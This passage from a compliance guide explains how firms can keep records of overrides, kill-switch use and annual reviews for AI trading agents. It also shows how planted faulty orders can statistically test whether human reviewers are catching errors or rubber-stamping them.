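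These tests work only if the firm has saved the agent's inputs and can still use the same model. Suppliers retire old versions, so a firm should run the tests soon after an incident or negotiate continued access. The tests also can't reveal a cause that nobody thinks to vary. For an examiner, the saved inputs and actions are stronger evidence than the agent's account of them.

### Overrides and incidents

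When a person lets a blocked order through, the record should show who authorised it, who in risk management verified it and what made the case exceptional, because RTS 6 allows the override only under those conditions. The firm should also record every use of the kill switch, including what prompted it, which orders were open and how long they took to cancel. DX Research Group recommends reconciling an agent's records, repeating earlier tests and obtaining new explicit authorisation before anyone restarts it, and each of those steps leaves a document that an examiner can ask to see.

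Staff need to write these records at the time of the review. In 2010, a compliance officer at Wells Fargo Advisors, a US brokerage firm, reviewed suspicious trades that an employee had made before a takeover of Burger King was announced, and closed the review without finding a problem. After the SEC charged the employee with insider trading in 2012, the officer added lines to her notes that made the review look more thorough. The firm gave the SEC the altered document. In 2014, Wells Fargo Advisors admitted wrongdoing and paid $5 million to settle charges over its weak controls and the way it provided documents to the SEC.

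A time-stamped trail would have shown the late addition immediately. It would not have stopped the officer from writing poor notes, so a reviewer should have to give a reason before the software accepts a decision.

### The annual review

RTS 6 requires firms to turn their annual self-assessment into a validation report. The risk management function writes the report, internal audit checks it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. An examiner can compare two years' reports to see whether last year's problems have come back.

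A US broker's chief executive signs two certificates each year. Under FINRA's *Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes*, she certifies that the firm has "in place processes" to maintain, update and test its compliance policies. In the other, the market access certificate, she must certify the controls themselves, which Knight Capital's certificate failed to do. A chief executive who signs for controls on an agent's orders should therefore ask for evidence that the controls work, not just a list of procedures.

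### Why approval rates prove little

Firms can easily calculate how often their reviewers approve an agent's orders, but this rate is a poor measure of review quality. Suppose one order in 1,000 is faulty. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of orders, and a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%. A reviewer who rejected one order in 1,000 at random would match the perfect reviewer's approval rate but almost never catch a faulty order.

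Even the small difference between approval rates of 99.9% and 100% is unreliable evidence of whether a reviewer is catching faults. If each order independently has a 0.1% chance of being faulty, a batch of 1,000 has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of containing no faults, so a perfect reviewer would often approve every order.

The approval rate is more informative when approval triggers have already picked out the suspicious orders. In the previous section's example, ten of the 100 held orders were wrong. A perfect reviewer would approve 90% of them, and one who approved 99.9% would miss nearly every mistake. But the firm has to know roughly how many orders were faulty to interpret the rate, and it would have little need for the reviewer if it knew that for certain.

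Having a second person recheck a sample of approved orders may reveal little about what reviewers miss when faulty orders are rare. If one approved order in 1,000 is faulty, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing no faulty orders. The firm would have to recheck thousands of orders to learn much about its reviewers' errors.

### Planting faulty orders

A firm can directly measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting faulty orders among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports already test screeners this way by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags.

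Suppose the firm plants 60 faulty orders over a quarter, or about one a day, and its reviewers reject all 60. If they really missed 5% of such orders, the chance of this result would be:

0.95^60 ≈ 4.6%

The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%. When reviewers catch every planted order, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of planted orders, so showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300.

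To support the same 5% claim, the firm would need 93 planted orders if reviewers missed one, or 124 if they missed two. If reviewers missed six out of 60, the observed miss rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%.

The result applies only to the kinds of faults the firm planted. If the 60 orders covered six types of fault, such as a wrong currency or an unsuitable fund, reviewers saw only ten of each. Even if they caught all ten, they could still miss up to 26% of faults of that type. Combined results can also hide a careless reviewer, so the firm should report results for each person as well.

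Planting too many faulty orders can make reviewers look better than they are. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated luggage images for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planting one faulty order among 100 held orders should change reviewers' expectations very little, but planting ten would change them a lot.

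The firm should also count how many good orders reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted fault. The planted orders should look like the agent's real mistakes, including small orders that pass every automatic limit. The firm can tell reviewers that it runs tests, but not which orders are tests.

A planted order must never reach the market. Software outside the approval screen should block it after the reviewer decides, whatever the decision. As a second safeguard, the order can use a test account that the broker cannot trade for. After the test, the firm should clearly label planted orders in its permanent log, or an examiner may mistake them for real failures.

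None of the rules in the table requires this kind of test for human reviewers. But a firm that has run one can give an examiner an estimate of what its reviewers miss, which an approval rate or training certificate can't provide.

### Signs of rubber-stamping

Some warning signs are visible in ordinary records, though each can have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
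|---|---|---|
| Reviews that last a few seconds | The reviewer examined a group of similar orders together | Whether the same reviewer catches planted orders |
| Identical reasons on many approvals | The screen offers only a short menu of reasons | Whether any reason mentions facts about the order |
| No rejections, changes or overrides for months | The agent made very few mistakes | Planted orders and later client complaints |
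| Missing log entries | A system failed | The broker's records for the same period |
| Approvals while the reviewer was on leave | She was working remotely | Login records and whether someone else had her password |

Firms can interpret review times most easily by comparing them with the amount of material on the screen. Most people read fewer than 300 words a minute, so nobody can read a 300-word proposal in four seconds. Long reviews are weaker evidence of care, because reviewers who know the firm tracks their times can leave an order open while they do something else.

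In a 2021 case against Robinhood, FINRA relied on a mismatch between the broker's written procedures and its practice. The procedures made qualified principals responsible for approving customers who wanted to trade options. FINRA found that Robinhood instead relied on software it called "option account approval bots", with only limited oversight by those principals. The software approved some customers under 21 who claimed more than three years' experience of trading options, although they would have been too young to open an account three years earlier. Robinhood settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $57 million fine, which also covered outages and misleading information to customers.
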